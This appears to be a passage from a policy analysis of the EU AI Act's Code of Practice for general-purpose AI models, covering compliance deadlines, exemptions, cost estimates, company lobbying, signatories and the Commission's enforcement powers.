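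It is also hard to tell which improvements came from the code. Company representatives told Campos that the code was a much higher priority for them than the Seoul commitments, because they wanted to sell in Europe. Companies also had a safety framework template to copy, which METR (2025) published that August and based mainly on the code's safety chapter. Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation is perhaps the most likely example of the code's influence, because the code requires companies to cover that risk and the older promises do not mention it.

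But California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and fines them up to $1 million for each breach of their own framework. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both this law and the EU's. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its assessors as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, an American agreement.

Meta refused to sign the code, yet its framework improved over the same months as those of the companies that had signed, which makes it harder to credit the code for the signatories' progress. Meta was also the only one of eight companies whose overall grade rose between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, while four companies' grades fell. The two editions are not strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use and a new reviewer joined the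 panel.

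## Deadlines, exemptions and costs for a single model

Even a developer whose safety work already resembles what the code requires has to fit that work into its release schedule and pay for it. For example, a company that has signed the code might decide on Monday 1 March 2027 to train its first model above the compute threshold, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4 needed. It plans to release the model in the EU on Monday 4 October. The table gives the resulting dates, ignoring public holidays.

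| Date | What the company does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after it knows the model will cross the threshold |
| 12 April | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 19 April | Gives the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| 28 June to 23 July | Holds a public call for external evaluators, if it cannot find any | 20 business days |
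| 16 August to 10 September | Evaluates the model | 20 business days suits most risks |
| 4 October | Releases the model and submits the Model Report | By release |
| 25 October | Submits the full Model Report, if it has used the extension | 15 business days after release |
| 4 April 2028 | Updates the Model Report | Every six months, with exceptions |
| 4 October 2028 | Assesses its Framework | Every 12 months |
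| 4 October 2037 | May discard its technical records | Ten years after release |

These dates could change if the code is revised. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expected a review by 2027 at the latest. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for regular reviews, for example every two years.

### From notification to release

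The earliest deadlines fall before the main training run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before starting that run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It reports the estimate to two significant digits, here 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it reached that figure.

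Once a company notifies the Commission, it has four weeks to "confirm" its Framework, which means getting approval from everyone who has to approve it internally. In the example this happens in April, almost six months before release. The company must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release, which matters if it finds out late that its model will cross the threshold. If it notified the Commission only on 6 September, the four weeks would end on the day of release, so it would have to confirm the Framework by 20 September instead. A company that already has a Framework from an earlier model only needs to keep it up to date.

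During training, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute. The full assessment comes before release, and the code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Teams assessing different risks can work in parallel during those four weeks, and so can external evaluators, who also need adequate time.

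A company needs to issue the public call only if it has trouble finding external evaluators. The code gives the call as an example of the early search a company should make before going ahead without them. If nobody suitable applies, the company may rely on its own tests, but it must count the lack of outside tests as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. How often this happens will depend on who counts as suitable. The AI Office addressed that question at a workshop and in the resulting European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

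The schedule leaves a little over three weeks between the end of testing and release, which is enough unless the results are bad and the company has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. Another 20 business days of testing, starting on 13 September, would end on 8 October, after the planned release. A careful company would start testing earlier or promise its customers a later date.

The company may submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still supply an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The extension gives the company more time to write up its results, but it must still complete the full assessment before release.

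Torchio and Goodger object that companies need not give regulators the full report until release, so regulators may learn of a dangerous new capability too late. They propose requiring interim reports before deployment. This would give regulators more time to react, but companies would have to do much of the paperwork earlier, during the busiest part of a model's development.

### After release

The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. It requires another full assessment, although the company can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. No update is due if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The duty therefore falls mainly on companies that keep improving the same model.

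The company has to revise the report within a reasonable time, rather than waiting six months, if new training, additional tools or a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for calling the model safe. If the company itself plans such a change, it must finish the new assessment and report before customers get the changed model. The AI Office receives each update within five business days of its confirmation.

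Each year, the company must assess whether the Framework still suits its models, including those it expects to develop or use over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the Framework. It must also check at least every six months who has access to unreleased model parameters. If an external evaluator finds a problem with the model, the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

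Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report:

- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters.
- **Ten days** for a death.
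- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

Weekends appear to count towards these deadlines, which, unlike those for documents, are not set in business days. Suppose the company learns on 10 January 2028 that its model helped to disrupt a power grid, and it resolves the incident on 1 March. The initial report is due by 12 January. Because the incident is still unresolved four weeks later, an intermediate report is due by 9 February. The final report is due by 30 April, 60 days after the resolution. The company can omit information it does not yet have from the initial report. It can also cover similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period.

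The company must keep records of the incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later. It must keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years. Storing these files is cheap, but somebody must be able to find and explain them long after the company has replaced the model.

### Lighter duties for similar models

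A company with several models does not have to repeat all the work for each one. Under the code, a model is "similarly safe or safer" if it adds no material risk over a "safe reference model". In Campos's example, if Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, most of the effort will go into Opus.

Suppose the company in the example trains a large, a medium and a small model, each in its own training run above the threshold. If it had built all three from one main training run, the European Commission would generally treat them as versions of the same model. The company puts the large model through the full assessment for all four risks that every signatory must cover. Once the company has found the risks acceptable and the AI Office has the Model Report, the large model can serve as the reference.

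The small model scores no higher than the large one on any relevant benchmark. The company sees no materially different way in which the small model could cause harm, and knows of no difference in design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. The small model therefore qualifies for exemptions for all four risks. The company needs no external evaluators before or after release, no six-monthly updates and no published summary. It must still write a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies, but it can combine this with the large model's report if one assessment makes no sense without the other.

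The medium model has had extra training on computer code and does clearly better than the large one on a hacking benchmark. Because the models are compared risk by risk, the medium model can qualify for an exemption on weapons, loss of control and manipulation, but not on cyber offence. The company needs a full evaluation of its cyber offence risk, including outside testers. Assuming one outside evaluation per risk, the family needs five instead of twelve.

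The AI Office must have received the large model's report before that model can be a reference, and an interim report may not be enough. If all three models come out on the same day, a company that used the 15-day extension for the large one might therefore have to delay the smaller ones or assess them in full. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because an incident casts doubt on its safety, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

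A model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can also be a reference, even if it has never gone through the code's assessment, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must know the model well, and the code assumes that a company knows a model it developed itself. This benefits established developers more than newcomers, who could download a competitor's model but would rarely have all the information a full assessment requires.

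Torchio and Goodger doubt that this exemption will spare many new releases from outside testing, because companies want each release to stand out from the last. They are probably right about flagship models, whose main selling point is usually better performance. But cheaper models for everyday use often do not need to outperform the company's best model, so the saving on those could be considerable.

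### Exemptions for small firms and weaker models

The code has simpler rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750), categories that the EU also limits by turnover or assets. These firms can put less detail into their Model Reports if they lack the capacity for more. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and the board can review the company's risk management itself without an internal audit department. The firms can also ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations.

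These concessions reduce paperwork and management positions more than technical work. Small firms have the same deadlines as large ones for their Frameworks and incident reports, and their evaluations must meet the same standard. Few companies that can afford to train a model above the threshold are likely to be small enough to qualify, although a well-funded start-up might be.

The security exemption could be worth more. A model is exempt from the code's whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. The code also stops requiring a company to protect its model's parameters once it has published them.

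As downloadable models improve, more companies that trail the frontier will qualify for the exemption. It can therefore remove one of the most expensive duties from the companies least able to afford it, while the leading developers keep that duty in full. But the code has no rule for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. A company also can't be sure of the exemption while it is training a model, because it doesn't yet know how capable the model will be.

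### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the best-known attempt to estimate what such duties would cost for a general-purpose model. The organisation published it that December, when legislators negotiating the Act had not yet decided whether general-purpose models should have binding rules. The memo describes its calculations as "back-of-the-envelope", and they are easy to reproduce.

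For internal evaluation, the memo assumes an additional team of five. Three are operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year, and two are researchers at €424,906, the highest salary it found in a job advertisement for such work. Three months of this team costs about €362,500. The memo assumes that evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute, which gives 4.2 months for GPT-4:

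€362,500 × 4.2 / 3 = €507,500

An external evaluation costs about €92,000, which covers ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and a month's work by the company's staff to support the evaluators. The memo assumes a 75% chance that a model like GPT-4 fails and needs another evaluation, so the expected cost is 1.75 times as high, or €160,939. Documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000, which the memo bases on the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

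The memo compares the total compliance cost, €1,028,439, with the €456.5 million it estimates was needed to build GPT-4. The compliance cost is about 0.22% of that investment, which consists of €289.3 million for 25,000 specialised chips, €124 million for other hardware, €41.4 million for a year's salaries and €1.9 million for energy.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment | Share |
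|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €60.7 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234.5 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €456.5 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,992.5 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows about 33-fold between the smallest and largest models in the table, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. The memo's often-quoted upper figure of 1.34% is for a model with a tenth of the compute at which the Act now presumes systemic risk. For the models above that threshold, the memo's range is 0.07% to 0.42%.

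The memo's compliance figure for GPT-4 could be far too low without changing the result. Compliance would have to cost €22.8 million, about 22 times that figure, to reach 5% of the investment. The difference would pay for about 109 additional full-time staff for a year at the memo's lower salary of €200,000.

### What the estimate leaves out

The memo based its cost estimate on an earlier text, Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act. This was the strictest proposal then under negotiation, and the memo described the result as a likely upper bound. Article 28b required testing with independent experts, technical documentation and quality management, but it had no six-monthly reports or incident deadlines measured in days. The code does not require the same quality management system, though, so part of the €360,000 is for work that a signatory may not need to do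 in that form.

The memo's testing budget is reasonably realistic. Twenty business days are roughly a month, and a month of its five-person team costs about €121,000. If a team of that size spent a month on each of the code's four fixed risks, testing would cost €483,333, exactly what the memo allows for a model at the threshold. An outside evaluation for each risk would add about €368,000 in total, more than the memo expected. If the company had to repeat all of this once during the year, testing would cost €1.7 million. Adding the flat €360,000 would bring the total to about €2.1 million, twice the memo's figure for GPT-4 but still less than 0.5% of the investment in GPT-4.

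The memo counted only the cost of work companies weren't already doing. It assumed every affected company already employed testers, and added a team of five. The result is a reasonable estimate of the additional cost for a leading developer in 2023, but it is incomplete for a company that has no testers yet.

It also leaves out three potentially large costs. Protecting model parameters is probably the most important of these. Campos expected the measures against insiders to be slow and painful to introduce. Companies would pay for some of this protection even without the Act, because the parameters are their most valuable asset. They can also spread the cost over all their models, which makes it hard to say how much belongs to a single one.

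The memo also omits continuous monitoring. Someone has to look for incidents, be available when a two-day deadline starts, and answer the AI Office's requests for information. Ten people doing this full-time at €200,000 each would cost €2 million a year, about twice the memo's entire estimate. The code requires management to ensure those responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

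The remaining omission is the cost of a delayed release, which can be larger than all the salaries combined.

A company's spending also depends on its own choices. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. One company might run a few existing benchmarks, while another pays for laboratory studies. GovAI recommends making assessments more comprehensive and comparable, which would probably raise the minimum cost.

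The investment figure is as debatable as the costs. The memo counts the full price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for later models or rent them instead. The Future Society argues that capital is the real bottleneck because cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters. It also argues that compliance is an investment too, because it improves a company's reputation.

The compliance share depends heavily on the assumed training cost. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, compared with the memo's €234.5 million. If training costs €30 million, the memo's €0.98 million in compliance costs is 3.3% of that, about eight times the published share. Adding the memo's €41.4 million for salaries to the training cost lowers the share to 1.4%. The claim that compliance costs are negligible is therefore best supported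 for the very largest developers.

The Future Society was also arguing for a position, and in its memo it "confidently" recommended stricter rules than those under negotiation. Yet many of the memo's assumptions, including San Francisco salaries and a high failure rate in external evaluations, work against its conclusion. Its bias shows more in what it leaves out and in the large investment it uses for comparison.

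### Higher estimates for the Act as a whole

Critics of the Act's costs often cite higher figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the Act, says the costs are high enough to give them a reason to try. It cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and that it can add up to 17% to development costs.

Neither the 17% figure nor the €400,000 figure is specific to models with systemic risk, and they cannot both describe such a model. For GPT-4, 17% of the investment given in the memo would be about €78 million, nearly 200 times €400,000. The two figures agree only for a project that costs about €2.4 million, far less than it costs to train a model at the threshold. A fixed cost takes up a smaller share of a larger project's budget, so percentages from ordinary AI products are a poor guide to frontier models.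 The €400,000 is less than half of what The Future Society expected GPT-4's developer to pay.

### The cost of releasing later

A delay costs a company the additional profit the new model would have made in the meantime. If a model would add €100 million a year in profit, a four-week delay would cost about €7.7 million, more than seven times the memo's whole estimate for GPT-4. At €300 million a year, the same delay alone would cost about 5% of the investment in GPT-4. Falling behind a competitor could cost even more, since customers who have switched may not come back.

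These sums apply only if the code causes the delay. A company that already spends months on testing loses little. GPT-4's six months of internal use, for example, would have left plenty of time for 20 business days of testing. A company that normally releases a model as soon as training ends could lose the full four weeks, or eight if the first results are bad.

A company can also release its model elsewhere first, since the deadlines depend on when the model reaches the EU market. It then loses only its European revenue during the delay, while European customers have to wait for the model. Both the lost revenue and the wait are burdens of the rules that compliance budgets will not include.

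The most expensive delay would come from the duty not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Its cost can't be reduced to a typical figure, because most companies might never face such a delay, while one could lose an entire product. Preventing such releases is also the purpose of the rules, so a supporter would hardly count the cost as waste.

### A large provider and a small one

By the memo's figures, a developer pays €1.41 million for a 10^26 FLOP model and €0.98 million for a model at the threshold. But as a share of investment, the developer of the model at the threshold pays about six times as much.

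The gap widens if the smaller company has no safety staff. Suppose it rents computing power for a €30 million training run, hires a permanent evaluation team like the memo's for €1.45 million a year, and adds ten security engineers at €200,000 each. Together with the memo's €0.98 million, these hires would cost about €4.4 million in the first year, or 15% of the training cost. The large developer probably employs such people already and can use the same Framework, tests and security measures for several models.

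If the small company's model is less capable than a model anyone can download, the code no longer requires the company to secure it. The company then doesn't need the ten engineers, and its costs fall to about €2.4 million, or 8% of the cost of the training run. That is still heavy compared with the large developer's 0.07%, although the two percentages use different measures of investment. Most of the difference comes from building a safety team for the first time, which the company would not have to repeat for its next model.

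## What companies objected to, what the drafts conceded and who signed

Companies subject to the rules know their own costs better than any outside estimator does. But in their main objections to the code in 2025, they and their lobbyists did not estimate the cost of any safety duty. Companies also benefit from lighter rules whether or not the existing ones are expensive, so a complaint about a particular measure is better evidence than a general protest. It also matters which chapter the complaint is about, because the copyright and transparency chapters apply to ordinary models too.

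### Complaints about copyright and documentation

Google signed the code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage the development and release of models in Europe. It also acknowledged that the final text served Europe's economic goals better than the first version had. Of the three concerns, only the one about approvals relates mainly to the safety chapter. The concern about trade secrets applies to both the transparency and safety chapters, since each requires detailed technical information.

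Two unsigned papers on the second draft, both in the German parliament's lobby register, make more specific objections. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* proposes deleting two copyright measures because they would make companies prove that they had complied. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* calls the rules on opt-outs by copyright holders unworkable and objects to applying them outside the EU.

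Supporters of stricter rules think companies did well on copyright. The number of measures in the copyright commitment fell from eleven in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) to six in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). Torchio and Goodger doubt that the final version will change how large companies collect data, because it essentially covers only material they crawl from websites.

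Both lobby papers also objected to the documentation that providers of ordinary models must keep, on the grounds that details of a model's architecture and training would give away trade secrets. One suggested size bands instead of exact parameter counts. The drafters introduced a standard form that puts all the information in one place. This saves work, but companies worried about trade secrets will care more about what they have to disclose.

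### Complaints about the safety duties

Meta made the broadest charge. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also quoted his warning that this "over-reach" would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe. The mention of frontier models suggests that the safety chapter was at least part of Meta's objection. But Kaplan did not name a measure in either quotation, so the charge is hard to test against the code's text.

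A company that refuses to sign the code may still have to do much of what it objected to. Supporters say a company can comply with the Act without signing, but Mätzler writes that by August 2026 the AI Office expected providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means.

The lobby paper *Key opportunities* objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, and to detailed instructions for protecting model parameters. It said that reviewing the Framework every six months would take engineers away from safety work to write redundant documents. It also said that testing how a model behaves in finished products was largely a job for the companies that make those products.

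The drafters made some concessions. In the third draft they dropped all the numerical performance indicators, and the final code lets a company replace a security measure with another that achieves the same purpose. Nemitz and Oueslati warned against conceding too easily, because some providers will always call rules too prescriptive while others call them too vague.

The objection to outside testing is the most useful one because it describes what companies were doing at the time. The second draft would have given external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models on the market, and adequate time and resources. According to *Key opportunities*, this went far beyond the norms then developing, under which companies admitted selected assessors under strict conditions. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate that gap, but it is probably real, since Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who welcomed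 the code, also listed external testing among the areas where it went beyond current practice.

Providers also told the drafters that compulsory outside testing could become a system of official approval before release, in a field with few qualified testers. Google's remark about slower approvals may reflect the same worry. The drafters responded in notes to the second draft that a company would have to give the AI Office its Model Report only at release, could disagree with the evaluators' recommendations, and could rely on its own tests if it had searched in good faith for evaluators and found none. This largely answers the objection about approval, because no official has to agree before a model is released. Testing still delays release, because a company must finish it first.

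On trade secrets, the drafters cited the AI Office's legal duty to keep the information it receives confidential. Companies have to trust the AI Office to do so, and a leak could be expensive, but that expense is a risk rather than a regular cost.

### How the safety duties changed between drafts

The second draft had 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, the third had 16 and the final code has ten. Part of that drop came from merging commitments, so the drafters lightened the code less than the totals suggest. The table follows six duties from the second draft to the final code.

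| Duty | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with narrow exceptions | Somewhat heavier |
| List of risks | Five compulsory, others to consider | Others now for "potential consideration" | Four compulsory, plus a systematic search for others | Mixed |
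| Public disclosure | Framework and Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary | Lighter |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay; keep records for 12 months | Report without undue delay | Report within 2 to 15 days; keep records for five years | Heavier |
| Review of the Framework | Every six months | Still a separate commitment | Every 12 months | Lighter |
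| Protection of whistleblowers | Reporting channels and legal protections | No retaliation | One element of a healthy risk culture | Lighter |

External evaluation was already controversial in the first draft, published in November 2024. Some participants wanted a stricter duty, and others wanted evaluation to be entirely voluntary. As a compromise, the second draft required outside assessors only in certain cases. The third draft required outside assessment unless a company had a reason to go without it, and the final code kept this approach.

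Industry lost the argument over outside testing. The final code also narrowed the acceptable reasons for avoiding it. Under the second draft, a company could do so by showing that its model was similar to one already on the EU market. Under the final code, it must know the other model well enough to make a detailed comparison, which will usually mean one of its own. Outside evaluators can also publish sooner, normally after at most 30 business days rather than the 60 days the second draft suggested.

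The list of risks changed between drafts. Torchio and Goodger count six systemic risks in the first draft. The second had a compulsory list of five: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. It also had a second list, including privacy and major accidents, which companies only had to consider. Illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list in that draft, although Torchio and Goodger report criticism that the division made large-scale discrimination optional. It is no longer on the compulsory list in the final code.

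Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because they think it no longer ranks the risks, although signatories must still assess four of them in every case. They also point out that signatories must now systematically analyse whether other risks, such as child sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, are systemic. Signatories therefore have one fewer compulsory risk to assess but must search more thoroughly for others. Whether they have more work overall depends on how many of those other risks meet the Act's definition.

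The public disclosure requirements became lighter at every stage. Providers had complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft allowed them to remove sensitive commercial details and to publish the model cards they usually released anyway. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the final code requires only summaries. Torchio and Goodger list public transparency among the requirements that the final code preserved, but the final requirement is much weaker than the second draft's.

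These concessions on disclosure help to explain why parts of the code resemble existing practice. After companies objected to a more demanding early proposal, the drafters moved the text towards what companies already did. Supporters can still call the resulting duty light, but company lobbying is part of the reason.

Participants mostly liked the incident-reporting duty but asked the drafters to make it clearer. In the final code, the drafters replaced "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines and lengthened the period for keeping records.

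The whistleblower provisions matter less than the table suggests, because Article 87 of the Act applies EU whistleblower law directly. Torchio and Goodger still want the code's own protections restored.

### The dispute over access to the drafters

Nemitz and Oueslati based their charge of privileged access on bilateral meetings between the Commission and a few leading US companies, and on those companies' exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, had published a similar complaint about privileged meetings and workshops in April 2025. Torchio and Goodger add that experts in the working groups found the Commission much less transparent from around the third draft.

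Some of this contact was publicly known. The second and third drafts both list workshops for providers among the main steps in the process. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The more serious charge is that a few companies were shown a text that other participants could not see. Torchio and Goodger, who share much of the concern, still conclude that the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process well.

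If the leading companies did help shape the final text, it is more plausible that they can accept it. The extent of their lobbying suggests they expected at least some of the duties to affect their business. But the final text kept outside testing, one of the duties they had most clearly opposed, so their influence was limited.

### The executives' letter

The European executives who asked for a two-year pause on 3 July 2025 had a different complaint. AFP counted 46 of them in *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). By July 2026, the list published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign led by the investment firm General Catalyst, had grown to 58 names. They included executives from Lufthansa, Carrefour, BNP Paribas, the sugar producer Südzucker and the games maker Ravensburger. Of the companies represented, only Mistral is also on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of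 developers above the compute threshold. A few others build AI models too, such as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs.

The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and objected that the rules for general-purpose models would apply from August although the code was not yet out. They did not mention systemic risk or any of the four duties in Article 55. The pause they wanted would also have covered the rules for high-risk AI systems, which probably mattered more to most of them. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* noted that they did not dispute the law's principles.

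The letter therefore provides little information about the burden the safety chapter places on a developer. But it points to a burden on other companies that supporters can miss when they count only the covered firms. If an American developer delays a model's European release because of the rules, a European manufacturer that wants to build on it has to wait. The executives feared for "the ability of all industries to deploy AI" at the scale that global competition required, although they gave no example of a delayed model.

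Kaplan cited the letter to support Meta's refusal to sign the code. TipRanks quotes Kaplan as naming Bosch, Siemens and SAP among the companies behind the letter. In July 2026 the initiative's list included none of the three, though it did include Siemens Energy, a separate company.

Supporters replied, in part, that regulation was not Europe's main problem. Nemitz and Oueslati cited Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who had said earlier in 2025 that the key problems were fragmented markets and too little use of AI. Three days after their article appeared, Mensch's name was on the letter. The two views are consistent, since regulation can be a smaller problem and still be worth postponing. Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that a clear standard would benefit companies by making the risks of AI insurable and customers more willing to use AI. In November 2026, The Future Society and other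 groups likewise told EU leaders that full enforcement would benefit European companies (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission refused the pause. In June it had said it was open to one if the tools for complying were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). After the letter it insisted on the legally binding deadlines, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. In 2026 another unsigned paper in the German lobby register, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, asked legislators to extend their planned delay of the high-risk rules to the rules for general-purpose models, pausing the latter until at least August 2028. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules nevertheless began in August 2026.

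### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the code had 26 signatories when the Commission first named them on 1 August 2025. A later Commission list, current in April 2026, had 28 full signatories plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. By 9 September 2026, the list had 21 full signatories plus xAI. Eight lesser-known organisations, such as Accexible and Lawise, were no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list does not include reasons for the changes. None of the eight had a model on Epoch's list.

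| Position in September 2026 | Developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Microsoft, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | None |
| Publicly refused | Meta | None known |
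| Not on the Commission's list | Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, NVIDIA, Zhipu | Not counted |

Five of the twelve developers on Epoch's list had signed the safety chapter, and those five had trained 23 of the list's 33 models. TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed, and the three Chinese developers on Epoch's list had still not signed a year later. They may not offer the relevant models in the EU, in which case they would have no reason to sign.

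Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the code even though their chief executives had also signed the letter asking for a pause. They evidently would have preferred a delay, but signed once it was clear that the rules would apply.

### What a signature shows about the burden

A company that signs the code shows that it expects signing to be a cheaper or safer way to comply with the Act than the alternative, but the duties could still be expensive. For example, a company would sign if the code would cost it €5 million and proving compliance another way would cost €8 million, but it would also sign if the costs were €50 million and €80 million.

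Companies had several reasons to sign the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that American courts might treat a refusal to implement the code as a lack of reasonable care, which would increase the damages a company could owe if its model caused harm. Signing also gives companies a say in what the vaguer measures mean, through a signatory taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Chatham House concluded that many companies had signed to avoid the risks of non-compliance and damage to their reputation.

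In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety and security work aligned with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This fits the supporters' view that leading developers can meet the duties without great difficulty. However, OpenAI could have given much the same explanation if it had spent the previous year changing its practices to fit the code, and it had a strong reason to present itself as ready because it was about to face a regulator.

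xAI's choice is more informative, because it treated the chapters differently. It accepted the safety chapter, which has most of the code's commitments, and rejected the rest of the code as "overreach". For xAI, at least, the main objection was to the transparency and copyright rules. That supports the supporters' claim to some extent, but xAI's safety record was weak when it signed. It had released Grok 4 the month before without a model card, so its signature can hardly mean that it was already doing what the chapter requires.

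Meta's refusal to sign is weaker evidence of a heavy burden than it first appears. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the company announced its decision in February 2025, five months before the final text existed, so it could have judged the first two drafts but not the final duties. In June 2026 Meta was also the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the American government review its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Its objection may therefore have as much to do with outside review in general as with the burden of the European rules.

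## Enforcement since August 2026

The same legal duty can be cheap or expensive, depending on how closely the regulator checks compliance. If the AI Office files a company's Model Report without comment, the company pays only for writing it, but if officials ask questions, the company must also pay for more tests and more lawyers.

Supervision was gentle in the first year, before the Commission could enforce the duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, calls it very cooperative. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even through the summary of training data that the Act makes compulsory. The official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming. Companies could therefore partly choose how much of the burden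 to take on that year.

### Powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four kinds of power over providers of general-purpose models. Cornelißen (2026) lists these powers by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The last column of the table lists the uses publicly known by early December 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests from August 2026 |
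| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The Commission's powers are meant to escalate. It asks questions first, and if the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself, with access that may extend to source code. Under the Act's recitals, independent experts might run these evaluations on the AI Office's behalf (European Union, 2024). An order under Article 93 normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, so the company might end up with a much more specific duty than anything in the code.

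In its online help for companies, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the AI Office as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fall short. It says that in one important way "nothing changes in August" for a company already in such a dialogue.

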